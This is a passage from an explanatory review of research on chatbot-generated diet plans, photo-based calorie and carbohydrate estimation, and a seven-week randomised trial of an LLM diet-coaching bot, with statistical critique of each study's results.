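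ChatGPT-4o's menus exceeded the limit on saturated fat that health authorities recommend, which is 10 percent of energy. Saturated fat made up 10.9 percent of energy in its ordinary menus, 12.4 percent in its fasting menus and 15.6 percent in its ketogenic menus, while the dietitians' menus averaged below 10 percent for all three diets. Its ordinary menus also had only 23 percent of energy from carbohydrate, compared with 52 percent in the dietitians' menus, although no one had asked for low-carbohydrate menus.

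Calcium, potassium and vitamin B1 fell below the recommended amounts. The calcium gap was the largest, with 707 mg a day in ChatGPT-4o's ordinary menus compared with 1,393 mg in the dietitians' menus. The other two shortfalls look milder, since the ordinary menus averaged about 3,400 mg of potassium and 1.1 mg of vitamin B1, close to the Polish standards Dobrowolski used (3,500 mg of potassium, and 0.9 mg of vitamin B1 for women or 1.1 mg for men).

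Ozlu Karahan and Kenger found no significant difference in calories between menus for overweight people and those for people with more severe obesity. But with 18 menus per weight group, only a large difference would have been significant. ChatGPT-4o gave the heaviest group 183 more calories than the lightest. The equation the dietitians used adds 10 calories a day per kilogram before counting activity, and the heaviest group weighed 28.5 kg more on average, so it needed at least 285 more calories a day. ChatGPT-4o seems to have adjusted for weight, but not by enough.

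The menus also changed when Ozlu Karahan and Kenger entered the same prompts in August, November and December 2024. The fasting menus fell from an average of 1,811 calories to 1,397, and the ketogenic menus fell from 2,180 to 1,762 between the first two rounds. The ordinary menus had about the same calories each time, but their carbohydrate share rose from 23 to 31 percent. OpenAI may have updated the model in between, and users would have no way to tell.

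The plans in Dobrowolski's 2026 study instead had too little fat by Polish standards, which recommend getting 30 to 40 percent of energy from fat. ChatGPT's plans got 22 percent, and those from the other two models were also below 30 percent overall. The prompts probably explain much of the difference between the two sets of plans. A request to lose weight may produce the low-carbohydrate diets that are popular online, while a request for a cheap, sustainable diet may produce one based on grains and beans. The 2026 plans had an acceptable amount of fat by the World Health Organization's range of 15 to 30 percent.

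In the 2026 test, ChatGPT's and Copilot's plans mostly contained enough vitamins and minerals, although ChatGPT's were often short of vitamin E. Gemini's lower-calorie plans were often deficient. No plan met the vitamin D standard on any day, but this is a weak criticism because people get most of their vitamin D from sunlight and Poland recommends supplements.

Comparisons with dietitians' menus are also biased towards the dietitians. Ozlu Karahan and Kenger wrote the dietitian menus in their study to fixed proportions of carbohydrate, fat and protein, so any menu with other proportions would look worse. Results were more even when US researchers judged dietitians and chatbots against outside standards. According to Nutrition Insight's *Scientists say AI like ChatGPT and Gemini can make personalized medical nutrition more accessible*, dietitians' meal plans for breast cancer patients came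 closer to the recommended calories, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's came closer to the recommended proportions. However, the chatbots ignored the patients' age, cancer stage and other illnesses.

### Plans for teenagers

*Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* (Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal, 2026) tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.1, Bing Chat and Perplexity on four imagined 15-year-olds, two overweight and two obese. The prompts, written in Turkish as a teenager might write them, gave age, height and weight and asked for a three-day weight-loss plan. The chatbots wrote 60 daily menus in total, and a dietitian who specialises in adolescents wrote a reference menu for each teenager.

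The chatbots' menus averaged 695 fewer calories a day than the dietitian's. The published regression figures imply averages of about 1,530 calories for the chatbots and 2,230 for the dietitian. The chatbots' menus also had 115 grams less carbohydrate, which supplied only 32 to 36 percent of their energy, while guidelines for that age recommend 45 to 65 percent. Protein made up a larger share of the chatbots' menus, but they still had 20 grams less of it because they were so much smaller.

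Part of the gap arises because the dietitian and the chatbots chose different treatments. The dietitian cut 500 calories a day for the two obese teenagers but none for the two overweight ones, whose weight should hold steady or rise more slowly while they grow. The chatbots wrote weight-loss diets, as the prompt asked. That is a reasonable reading of the request, but it is the wrong treatment for a growing 15-year-old who is overweight but not obese, and a dietitian would be expected to say so. No one used these menus, so the comparison can't show whether following them would cause harm.

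### When the stated calories are wrong

People following a diet plan usually rely on its stated totals, which can be wrong even if the menu is sensible. In *Comparison of the Accuracy, Completeness, Reproducibility, and Consistency of Different AI Chatbots* (2024), the calories stated for one complicated patient's menu differed from a dietitian's calculation by 45.5 percent for ChatGPT 4.0 and 55 percent for another chatbot, ZenoChat.

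*Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility* compared the nutrient values that models stated for their menus with what the menus contained, in March 2026, using the records of six real women with polycystic ovary syndrome. Four models wrote 216 daily menus. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, overstating the calories in its menus by an average of 531. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest percentage error for calories, but no model was consistently accurate across nutrients.

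The most worrying plans were those the researchers called "masked low-energy", which list at least 1,400 calories but supply fewer than 1,200. Diets that low normally need professional supervision. Gemini produced such a plan for each of the six women. A woman following one would think she was dieting moderately, and if she felt weak or hungry, she would have no reason to suspect the calorie count.

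Software that looks up each food and adds the totals would prevent most of these mistakes. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system by Papastratis and colleagues that pairs ChatGPT with a separate model trained to meet nutrition guidelines. Its diet plans were more accurate than those of a system that used ChatGPT alone.

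### Estimating a meal from a photo

Many people use a chatbot to track what they eat by photographing their plates. For *Validity and Reliability of Photo-Based AI Estimates of Meal Calories and Macronutrients*, Puell, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prepared and weighed 20 meals and photographed each from two angles beside a US quarter for scale. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated the calories, protein, carbohydrate and fat in each meal three times.

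On average, none of the models' estimates differed significantly from the true values, but the errors for individual meals were large and varied widely. The three repeats agreed closely (reliability 0.90 to 0.96), so asking again would rarely have exposed an error, as with exam questions.

In an earlier test, *Performance Evaluation of 3 Large Language Models for Nutritional Content Estimation* (2025), ChatGPT and Claude were both off by about 36 percent on a typical meal's calories, but their average errors were only 10 and 19 calories too low. Their estimates fell further below the true value as portions grew, so they tended to overestimate small meals and underestimate large ones, which helps explain why the average errors were so small. Someone who regularly eats large meals would therefore undercount calories day after day.

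Portion size seems to be the main difficulty. The same two models misjudged the weight of the food by 36 to 37 percent, almost exactly their error for calories. Nakagawa and Yamamoto (2026), in *Prompt Engineering and Model Selection for LLM-Based Nutritional Estimation from Food Images*, reach the same conclusion from more than 2,000 meal photos, but on weaker evidence. They point out that Claude's calorie estimates usually matched its own estimates of protein, fat and carbohydrate, but a model could do consistent arithmetic and still be wrong about what was in the dish.

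Claude Sonnet 4.6 was off by 117 calories on average for the US meals in that test, and salt was the hardest to estimate because it is invisible. Claude Opus 4.6 cost five times as much and did only slightly better. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse, and with one prompt it estimated 280 calories for 18 percent of a set of packaged foods. In *Image-Based Dietary Energy and Macronutrients Estimation with ChatGPT-5* (2025), the average error from photos alone was 123 calories, and it fell substantially when the prompt included details such as ingredients and amounts.

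The photo itself also matters. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, photographed 20 meals twice, changing the camera angle or the arrangement of the dishes, and had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 estimate each photo 60 times. They split the expected squared difference between estimates from photos A and B into two parts:

E[(A − B)²] = (μ_A − μ_B)² + Var(A) + Var(B)

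The expected squared difference between one estimate from each of two photos is the squared gap between the photos' average estimates, plus the variance of the estimates for each photo. If the averages differ by 12 grams of carbohydrate and each photo's estimates have a standard deviation of 5 grams, the sum is 144 + 25 + 25 = 194. Averaging repeated answers about each photo can reduce only the 50 that comes from the variances. GPT-5.1 was more sensitive to the change of photo than the older GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues suggest averaging over several photos, which would help with errors caused by the camera angle but not with oil that no photo shows.

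### Why a good average can still mislead

Researchers describe the spread of individual errors with limits of agreement. They subtract the true value from each estimate, take the average difference (the bias) and the standard deviation (SD) of the differences, and calculate:

limits of agreement = bias ± 1.96 × SD

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of them fall between the limits. For the teenagers' menus, the limits ran from 1,473 calories below the dietitian's figure to 82 above it.

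Wide limits matter most to people with type 1 diabetes, who count the carbohydrate in a meal to decide how much insulin to inject. Suppose a man needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams and eats five meals of 50 grams each:

| Meal | True carbohydrate | Chatbot's estimate | Error | Insulin needed | Insulin injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 g | 30 g | −20 g | 5 units | 3 units |
| 2 | 50 g | 40 g | −10 g | 5 units | 4 units |
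| 3 | 50 g | 50 g | 0 g | 5 units | 5 units |
| 4 | 50 g | 60 g | +10 g | 5 units | 6 units |
| 5 | 50 g | 70 g | +20 g | 5 units | 7 units |

Suppose a man with diabetes uses carbohydrate estimates to set his insulin dose for one meal a day from Monday to Friday. The average error is zero, so his average dose is exactly right, but the errors have a standard deviation of 15.8 grams and limits of agreement of about −31 to +31 grams. Monday's dose is too low and leaves his blood sugar too high. Friday's dose is two units too high and could make his blood sugar dangerously low, and Monday's low dose does nothing to correct that. According to Lian, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5*, errors of up to 10 grams usually have little effect, but errors of around 20 grams can matter a good deal.

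Zagaroli, Caione and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*, gave four models written descriptions of 124 meals, with the weight of each food, and compared their answers with values that two paediatric diabetologists and a nutritionist had agreed on:

| Model | Bias | Limits of agreement | Meals within 10 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | −0.3 g | −7.8 to +7.2 g | 98.4% |
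| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.8 g | −21.9 to +18.2 g | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | −1.1 g | −22.1 to +19.9 g | 89.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | −2.6 g | −25.2 to +20.1 g | 88.7% |

None of the four models showed a statistically significant bias in its carbohydrate estimates, but only ChatGPT-5 had limits of agreement narrow enough for dosing insulin. The other models' large errors came mostly in meals with more than 50 grams of carbohydrate, which need the most insulin. Claude's estimates were off by more than 10 grams for 46 percent of those meals. The reference values were also imperfect. About a third of the discrepancies that Zagaroli and colleagues noted for ChatGPT concerned the clinicians' figure or the database behind it.

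ChatGPT-5 did much worse from photos. Lian and colleagues tested it on 150 foods from Singapore's food stalls, restaurants, shops and homes, and its estimates were within 10 grams for 69.3 percent of them. It overestimated by 2.8 grams on average, and the published confidence interval implies limits of about −19 to +24 grams. NutriDish, a purpose-built app, was within 10 grams for 80.7 percent. The two studies used different foods, but the gap between 98 and 69 percent suggests that weighing the food and typing in the amounts gives a far safer answer than taking a picture.

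Estimation errors matter less in calorie counting for weight loss, because a week's total is more important than any one meal. Random errors partly cancel over the week, but an error repeated daily, such as misjudging the same breakfast, does not.

### Guidelines, combined illnesses and allergies

Older studies checked advice against medical guidelines instead of nutrient totals. *Is ChatGPT an Effective Tool for Providing Dietary Advice?* tested GPT-3.5 in November 2023, and the share of its advice that matched the guidelines ranged from 55.5 percent for sarcopenia (loss of muscle with age or illness) to 73.3 percent for non-alcoholic fatty liver disease. Most of the rest was incomplete or general, and only two recommendations contradicted a guideline. One was to eat regular snacks, which European obesity guidelines advise against. The researchers asked each question several times and graded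 the most complete answer, so a typical user would probably have received slightly worse advice.

GPT-3.5 did worse when one imagined patient had type 2 diabetes, obesity and chronic kidney disease. It recommended both prioritising lean protein and limiting protein, and it gave no advice on potassium or phosphorus. When the researchers added the stage of the kidney disease, it listed separate advice for each illness. The patient would have had to reconcile the three lists, a task that needs a dietitian.

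*Large language models in clinical nutrition* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which Niszczota and Rybicka had ChatGPT write diets for people with food allergies. ChatGPT usually left out the allergen, but it put almond milk in a nut-free diet. It also got portions and calories wrong. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nutrition Research* (2024) reports that allergens remained in 4 of the 56 cases and that ChatGPT gave no warning when the researchers deliberately requested a diet too low in energy.

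Four of the 56 diets, about 7 percent, contained the allergen. At that rate, a person who asked for ten diets would have roughly an even chance of getting at least one that contained it. Current models would probably make this mistake less often, but a simple program that checks each ingredient against a list would catch almond milk every time. Zhang and colleagues describe recipe systems that use such structured food data and filter out allergens, but researchers have not yet shown that these systems reduce dangerous errors in practice.

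## The seven-week randomised trial of LLM diet coaching

Exam scores, expert ratings and menu checks don't measure what happens when people act on the advice. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, gave 81 people a diet-coaching chatbot for seven weeks and recorded how closely they kept to their diet goals, how they felt and how often they used it. Two groups had a chatbot with LLM features, and a third had the same chatbot without them. The LLM features made no consistent difference to diet, mood or use. As far as Li and colleagues know, this was the first randomised controlled trial of diet coaching and counselling by an LLM.

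### A diet bot with two additions

Li and colleagues started from a bot without an LLM that Balloccu and Reiter (2022) had described in *Comparing informativeness of an NLG chatbot vs graphical app in diet-information domain*. People log their meals in the calorie-counting app MyFitnessPal and talk to the bot in the messaging app Telegram. The bot reads the food diary and fills in fixed sentence templates with the person's figures. It can summarise a day's calories and nutrients, or compare the first half of a month with the second and add a chart. In Balloccu and Reiter's online test, people understood diet data better through the bot than through ordinary diet apps, and thought it quicker and more useful.

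The first LLM feature rephrased the bot's messages to make them sound less repetitive. Li and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, a small version of Meta's Llama 3. A short instruction to rephrase each message caused mistakes because it left out what the message was for. For example, the model turned a template about needing at least three days of data to show a trend into cheerful advice to allow three days "to get into the swing of things". They fixed this by adding the user's request to each prompt. They also had to compress the model and run it on faster software, which cut the wait for a message from about 29 seconds to 1.1.

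The second feature was nutrition counselling. Li and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of Llama 3 8B, training it further on examples of the task.

### The counselling examples

The examples came from HAI-Coaching, a dataset that Balloccu, Reiter and colleagues (2024) describe in *Ask the experts*. They built it because no public collection of nutrition counselling existed. They paid 816 online workers to each describe three struggles with food, healthy eating or related topics, which produced 2,448 short texts.

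With help from nutrition experts, the researchers sorted the struggles into 12 topics. The most common were cravings and habits (17.7 percent), lack of time or energy (15.7), emotions (14.0), social pressure (13.3) and motivation (10.6). Only 44 struggles, or 1.8 percent, were about not knowing enough about food or exercise. People can't report gaps they haven't noticed, so the true share may be higher. Even so, the knowledge that a dietitian exam tests would solve few of the problems these people described.

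For each struggle, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote ten versions of four kinds of reply:

- a reflection, which sums up the problem so that the person feels heard;
- a comfort, which offers support and understanding;
- a reframing, which puts the problem in a more positive light;
- a suggestion, which gives practical advice.

Thirteen nutrition experts marked the 97,920 replies as safe or unsafe. They called a reply safe if it fitted its category and posed no realistic risk of physical or psychological harm. They marked about 85 percent as safe. The share was lowest for struggles involving mental health, at 77 to 81 percent depending on the kind of reply. All 13 experts marked a shared sample of 400 replies, but only one expert marked each of the others.

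Experts described many of ChatGPT's replies as "safe but useless" and attributed this to ChatGPT knowing nothing about the client. For example, when someone wrote about getting lazy in cold weather, ChatGPT suggested setting reminders, which an expert said would not help because the problem was willpower. Some replies were worse. When one person had gained weight while taking medication for depression and anxiety, ChatGPT advised keeping a journal of food and exercise. An expert called this dangerous because the weight gain was outside the person's control.

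All the experts agreed that ChatGPT was not ready to do nutrition counselling unsupervised. Balloccu and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that the two experts who helped define the four kinds of reply saw them as a simpler process that could help a specialist, not as full counselling. In the trial, the bot sent such replies straight to participants.

### A conversation about stress eating

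Li and colleagues give the example of a person who tells the bot, "I eat more because of stress". The bot first sends a reflection, asking whether the person means they eat more when they feel stressed. If the person says it has misunderstood, it tries again, up to a set number of times.

Once the person accepts the reflection, the bot comforts them and reframes the behaviour. In the example, it says that turning to food is an understandable way to cope with stress, and that noticing the connection is good because the person can now do something about it. It then asks whether the person would like a suggestion. If so, it recommends starting a mindfulness practice the next day, such as deep breathing or meditation, to manage stress and reduce cravings, and the conversation ends.

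The reply is kind and harmless, but it would suit almost anyone who eats under stress. A dietitian would probably first ask when the stress comes and what the person has already tried, and would follow up later. The bot asked only whether it had understood. Its counselling model also had no access to the food diary, although another part of the bot read it every day.

### Good scores before the trial

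Li and colleagues asked 20 English-speaking online workers to compare 11 template messages with their rephrased versions. On average, 65 percent preferred the rephrased version and 72 percent thought it sounded more natural. Most workers preferred the rephrased version of all 11 messages, though for three of them the share was only 55 percent.

Six of the 20 workers reported a difference in meaning in at least one message. Four of them cited the same message, in which the numbers seemed to differ between versions. One worker read that the user had reached 60 percent of their protein goal in the template and 40 percent in the rephrased version. Li and colleagues attribute such reports to workers misreading the numbers in isolated cases. If the model did swap the figures, that would be a serious mistake in a diet report, worse than stiff wording.

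To choose a counselling model, Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models and used BLEU and BLEURT to compare their replies with reference replies from HAI-Coaching. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases a text shares with a reference text. BLEURT is a trained model that estimates how similar in meaning two texts are. Higher scores are better for both.

| Model | BLEU, one reference | BLEU, three references | BLEURT |
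|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 19.2 | 36.5 | −0.14 |
| FLAN-T5 base | 20.3 | 34.8 | −0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 17.5 | 27.1 | −0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.5 | 25.5 | −0.18 |
| GPT-2 medium | 10.7 | 22.5 | −0.38 |
| BabyLlama | 10.3 | 22.3 | −0.42 |

Llama 3 did best on two of the three measures. Li and colleagues also read samples of the replies. They rejected four models for failing to write useful support, and FLAN-T5 because its replies often contradicted themselves or missed the point.

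These scores are a poor measure of counselling quality. BabyLlama had the lowest BLEU scores in this test but the highest, 91.9, when Balloccu and colleagues compared models' replies with all of the safe replies for each struggle. ChatGPT wrote almost all of the reference replies, including the ones that experts considered useless, so a model could score well by being just as generic. Balloccu and colleagues noticed that their fine-tuned models kept telling people to set small, achievable goals, whatever the struggle.

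Li and colleagues present the trial as one where good intrinsic results didn't carry over to real life. That is fair for the rephrasing, which people did prefer, but less fair for the counselling, because they report no expert ratings of the fine-tuned model's replies, and the experts who judged ChatGPT's replies had already warned that many were of little use.

### How the trial worked

Li and colleagues ran the trial in May and June 2024. They enrolled 87 people, recruited through social media, flyers and direct contact in several places. Six dropped out, mostly for lack of time or interest, and 81 finished. Most participants were women, and most were well educated and could read nutrition information without much difficulty. Some wanted to lose weight, some to maintain it and some to gain it.

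Li and colleagues assigned participants to three groups at random:

| Group | People who finished | Diary reports | Rephrasing by LLM | Counselling by LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26 | Yes | No | No |
| Rephrased | 27 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the baseline and rephrased groups should show any effect of rephrasing, and comparing the rephrased and full groups should show any effect of counselling. But every group had a working diet bot, so the trial measured what an LLM adds to a bot and couldn't show whether either kind of bot is better than no help.

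Participants had to log their meals every day, use the bot at least five times a week and fill in a short questionnaire about their feelings each week. For each completed week they got a voucher, worth €8 in each of the first six weeks and €16 in the last, or €64 in all. The full group could ask for counselling at any time, and the bot also offered it every Friday.

The bot also sent reminders. At 10 a.m. it checked the previous day's diaries and asked about any that looked wrong, such as one with fewer than four foods or less than half of the person's calorie goal. At 4 p.m. it reminded anyone who had logged nothing that day, and at 6 p.m. it prompted anyone who hadn't used it for 36 hours. Prompts to record food may well change what people eat, but all three groups got these messages, so any benefit from them would be the same in every group.

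### Diet goals

MyFitnessPal sets each user goals for calories and nutrients. Li and colleagues measured dietary adherence as the distance between what a person logged and the goal, as a percentage of the goal. Someone with a goal of 2,000 calories who logs 1,500 or 2,500 is 25 percent off. These are the average distances in week 1 and week 7, where a fall is an improvement:

| Goal | Baseline | Rephrased | Full |
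|---|---|---|---|
| Calories | 22.0 → 21.3 | 25.4 → 24.3 | 26.7 → 23.4 |
| Carbohydrate | 35.0 → 32.5 | 31.9 → 32.8 | 37.6 → 31.2 |
| Protein | 35.4 → 30.9 | 35.8 → 34.2 | 36.0 → 34.6 |
| Fat | 39.0 → 38.5 | 35.7 → 37.1 | 36.2 → 37.2 |
| Sodium | 50.7 → 49.6 | 52.0 → 61.1 | 57.8 → 50.3 |
| Sugar | 52.9 → 50.3 | 49.0 → 49.3 | 50.0 → 53.1 |

The full group improved more than the other groups on calories, carbohydrate and sodium. But it had started furthest from the goal on all three, and people who have an unusually bad first week tend to do better later without any help. In week 7, the full group was still further from its calorie goal than the baseline group was. The baseline group, which had no LLM, was the only one that moved closer to all six goals.

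The changes were also small. For a person with a goal of 2,000 calories a day, the full group's improvement of 3.3 points would mean getting 66 calories a day closer to the goal, compared with 13 for the baseline group's improvement.

Li and colleagues then used a linear mixed-effects model, which accounts for each person's starting level, to test whether one group's distance from the goal changed faster from week to week than another's. They compared each pair of groups on each of the six goals, for 18 comparisons in total. In the only statistically significant one, the full group's carbohydrate distance improved by 1.34 points a week relative to the rephrased group's (p = 0.02). The difference between the full and baseline groups on carbohydrate was about half as large and not significant (p = 0.23). The other 16 p-values ranged from 0.21 to 0.98.

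Distance from a goal is a poor measure for sodium and sugar, because health guidelines treat them mainly as limits and this measure counts eating less than the goal as a failure. A man with a goal of 60 grams of sugar who cuts down from 60 grams to 30 goes from a perfect score to 50 percent off. Some of the apparent failure on those two goals might therefore reflect people eating better. The measure makes more sense for calories and protein, and neither showed a significant difference between any two groups.

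### Positive and negative affect

Li and colleagues expected counselling to help most with people's feelings. They measured these every week with a short form of the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a questionnaire that gives separate scores for pleasant and unpleasant feelings. People rate how strongly they have felt each of ten emotions from 1 to 5. Each score adds up the ratings for five emotions, so it runs from 5 to 25, and a person can score high or low on both at once. *Validation of the WHO-5 Well-Being Scale among Adolescents in Ghana* lists the items in the version that Li and colleagues cite: determined, attentive, alert, inspired and active for positive affect, and afraid, nervous, upset, ashamed and hostile for negative affect.

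The questionnaire is reasonably reliable for something so short. *Can sensory and semantic priming enhance the effects of guided self-compassion meditation?* cites reliability values of 0.78 for the positive score and 0.76 for the negative score, where 1 would mean that the five items in a score always rise and fall together.

Li and colleagues may have used a slightly different list, because their breakdown by emotion includes "enthusiastic" and "scared", which are not in the version they cite. If their list left out "ashamed", the questionnaire did not measure a feeling that matters to many dieters. Several people who described their struggles for HAI-Coaching wrote about feeling guilty or disgusted after eating.

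| Score | Baseline | Rephrased | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affect, week 1 → week 7 | 15.52 → 15.40 | 14.81 → 16.77 | 14.30 → 14.30 |
| Negative affect, week 1 → week 7 | 8.56 → 8.44 | 10.69 → 9.77 | 8.26 → 8.78 |

The counselling group had no change in positive affect and a slight rise in negative affect. The rephrased group, whose bot only varied its wording, improved most on both scores. None of the differences between groups was significant. The closest to significance was the rise in the counselling group's negative affect relative to the rephrased group's (p = 0.08), which would count against counselling. But the rephrased group started with the highest negative affect, so its score had the most room to fall.

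Li and colleagues also looked separately at people who wanted to lose, maintain or gain weight. Among those trying to lose weight, people who got counselling came closer to their calorie and protein goals than the other groups did, but their negative affect fell less. Among those trying to gain weight, people who got counselling did worse on most nutrients. This may be because the counselling model had learned mostly from people trying to eat less, as the large share of struggles about cravings and habits suggests. But with 28 people split across three goals, there were only about nine per goal, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

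### How much people used the bot

Use of the bot fell in all three groups. These are average figures per person for weeks 1 and 7, where a conversation is a run of messages less than five minutes apart:

| Measure | Baseline | Rephrased | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent by the user | 23.2 → 9.8 | 24.3 → 10.2 | 27.8 → 13.4 |
| Conversations | 8.1 → 5.2 | 7.7 → 5.6 | 7.5 → 6.3 |
| Days of use | 5.3 → 4.4 | 5.3 → 4.7 | 4.9 → 5.1 |

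Messages fell by 58 percent in both the rephrased and baseline groups, although rephrasing was supposed to keep people interested. The only significant result was that the full group had a better trend in days of use than the baseline group (p = 0.02). The full group used the bot on slightly more days in week 7 than in week 1, while the baseline group used it on about one day fewer.

The Friday offer of counselling could explain the week 7 gap of about three-quarters of a day, even if nobody found the counselling helpful. It gave the full group one extra reason a week to open the bot. Li and colleagues also point to the offer, and don't count the result as evidence of a consistent benefit.

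Participants also had to use the bot five times a week, so the figures partly measure compliance with the trial's terms. Without vouchers, use would probably have fallen faster. Every group was paid the same, so the payment shouldn't have favoured any of them, but it could have hidden a difference between them. If people with the plain bot would otherwise have quit in week 3 and people with the counselling bot in week 6, paying both to stay would make them look alike.

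### Two significant results out of 33

A p-value below 0.05 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. Researchers who make one comparison therefore have a 5 percent risk of a false positive if there is no real effect. With 18 comparisons the risk is much higher. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of them gives a false positive is 0.95 multiplied by itself 18 times:

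0.95¹⁸ = 0.40

The chance of at least one false positive is therefore about 60 percent (1 − 0.40), so even if neither LLM feature affected diet, the trial would have been more likely than not to produce a result like the one for carbohydrate.

The 18 comparisons aren't independent. Most calories come from carbohydrate, protein and fat, so people who miss one goal tend to miss another, and each group appears in two of the three comparisons for every goal. This probably brings the chance of at least one false positive below 60 percent, but it would still be far above 5 percent. The Bonferroni correction, a common and fairly strict remedy, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. That lowers the threshold to about 0.003, and the carbohydrate result of 0.02 is well above it.

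The trial also had six comparisons for affect and nine for use, for a total of 33. If all were independent and the LLM features had no effect, there would be an average of 1.65 false positives (33 × 0.05) and about an even chance of two or more. Li and colleagues found two significant differences.

Li and colleagues treat the carbohydrate result as probably spurious, and that seems the best reading. The counselling wasn't aimed at carbohydrate in particular, and the gap between the full and rephrased groups was wider because the rephrased group got slightly worse while the full group got better. These two groups differed only in counselling, so they are the right ones for testing its effect, and a p-value of 0.02 would be fairly good evidence if the researchers had named that comparison in advance as the main one.

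### What participants thought of it

In the final questionnaire, more than 39 percent of participants said the original bot's charts had helped them understand their nutrition data. Participants also liked the diary reminders and the comparisons between time periods.

Many participants had trouble getting the bot to understand them, especially if they made typing mistakes or wrote dates in an unexpected way. Complaints about this came from 32 percent of the baseline group, 59 percent of the rephrased group and 50 percent of the full group. All three groups used the same software for interpreting messages, which was not an LLM. The difference may be due to chance, but people may also expect more of a bot that writes naturally and be more annoyed when it fails to understand a date. Some participants compared the bot unfavourably with ChatGPT.

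Some participants liked the supportive tone of the counselling. Others found the advice generic or unhelpful, or thought the comforting messages got in the way of a useful answer. One participant objected to a reframing that presented snacking as a way to give the body energy, which could encourage the habit the person was trying to change. Participants also wanted meal suggestions, which Li and colleagues had left out for safety reasons. The nutrition experts had made much the same complaints about HAI-Coaching.

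### Objections to the trial

The trial used Llama 3 8B, which was a small model even in 2024, and people now use much better ones. Li and colleagues accept that a larger model might have given better counselling. They chose a small one because of their hardware, and because the bot had to answer many participants within seconds. A 2026 model would surely write more varied and specific replies from the same information. But it would still have had no information about what the person had eaten that week, since the counselling had no access to the diary. Li and colleagues list this lack of access as a limitation, and several participants noticed it.

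The paper also acknowledges that the training data was generic. Experts had filtered the HAI-Coaching dataset for safety but not for usefulness, so the model learned from many replies that were safe but not very useful. The trial therefore tested this particular dataset as much as it tested LLMs. A general chatbot with no special training might have done better or been more harmful.

Li and colleagues write that a trial with an open-ended chatbot, one that could answer any question, would have been too dangerous for anyone to allow. That is a reasonable position for researchers responsible for their participants. But it means the trial tested something quite unlike the open-ended chatbots that millions of people already ask about food, with no one checking their diaries.

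The bot lost access to MyFitnessPal from 18 to 21 June, between weeks 4 and 5, so it couldn't report on anyone's diet. Li and colleagues asked people to keep logging their meals and relaxed the daily requirements. The disruption affected every group, so it probably made differences between them harder to detect without favouring any group.

A mistake in training the counselling model affected only the full group. Li and colleagues had trained the model on one safe reply of each kind for each struggle and accidentally left out about seven times as many further examples. They replaced it with a retrained version in time for week 5, so the full group used the weaker model for four of the seven weeks. When later asked whether the counselling had improved since the start, eight of these participants said it had, seven said it hadn't and 13 were neutral. The retraining evidently made no dramatic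 difference, although by then people were using the counselling less and had fewer chances to notice.

The diet results depend on what people chose to log. The morning checks would catch an empty diary or an entry for more than a kilogram of one food, but not a forgotten biscuit. The comparison between groups would still be fair if people in all groups forgot about as much, but not if the counselling changed how honestly they logged. For example, a person who felt supported might admit to more snacks and so appear to eat worse than someone who left them out. The trial had no independent measure of diet to check this.

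Seven weeks is also a short time to change how someone eats. Li and colleagues chose that length because of their funding, and note that no earlier trial had shown how long LLM counselling might take to work. A longer trial would give a slow effect more time to appear. But people were already sending about half as many messages in week 7 as in week 1, so by week 20 hardly anyone might still have been using the bot.

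### What the result does and doesn't rule out

The trial was inconclusive about whether the LLM features helped. For calories, the full group's distance from the goal fell by 0.38 points a week more than the baseline group's (p = 0.38). These figures imply a standard error of about 0.43 and a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.23 points a week in favour of the LLM features to 0.47 points against them.

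Over the six weeks between the first and last measurements, that is a range from 7.4 points better to 2.8 points worse. For someone with a goal of 2,000 calories, the LLM features might have brought them about 150 calories a day closer to the goal or moved them about 55 calories further away. An improvement of 150 calories a day would be worthwhile from a free chatbot, but with 26 to 28 people in each group, the trial was too small to distinguish it from no effect.

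The results are evidence against a large effect on calories. If the bot's counselling had halved people's distance from their calorie goal, the trial would very probably have detected it. The results also suggest that more natural wording is not enough to keep people interested, since the rephrased group lost interest as fast as the baseline group.

The data support Li and colleagues' narrower conclusion that there was no evident benefit in the setup they investigated. Their title goes further by referring to LLMs that can't help, and their conclusion also describes the models as unable to promote dietary adherence, ease the emotional load of dieting or increase engagement. The trial tested one small model with generic training and no access to the diary, on 81 fairly well-educated people who were paid to take part. A system that used the diary, remembered last week's plan and asked how it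 had gone would be a different treatment, and we can't predict its effects from this trial.

The trial was also not quite a test of a product in ordinary use, despite the words "real-world evaluation" in the paper's subtitle. Reiter, who co-wrote the paper, reserves the term "impact evaluation" for studies of systems already in everyday use. In *More on evaluating impact*, Reiter (2025) writes that studies of other behaviour-change apps not yet in everyday use don't qualify, though they give insight into how well the apps work. The diet trial doesn't qualify by that standard either, because the bot was a research system and the vouchers kept people using it.

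### Since the trial

*A Diet Coaching Chatbot Using Neural Language Models*, a diploma thesis on the bot at Charles University in Prague, was defended in February 2025. Li and colleagues presented the trial that October at a language generation conference in Hanoi, and they have made their code and results public.

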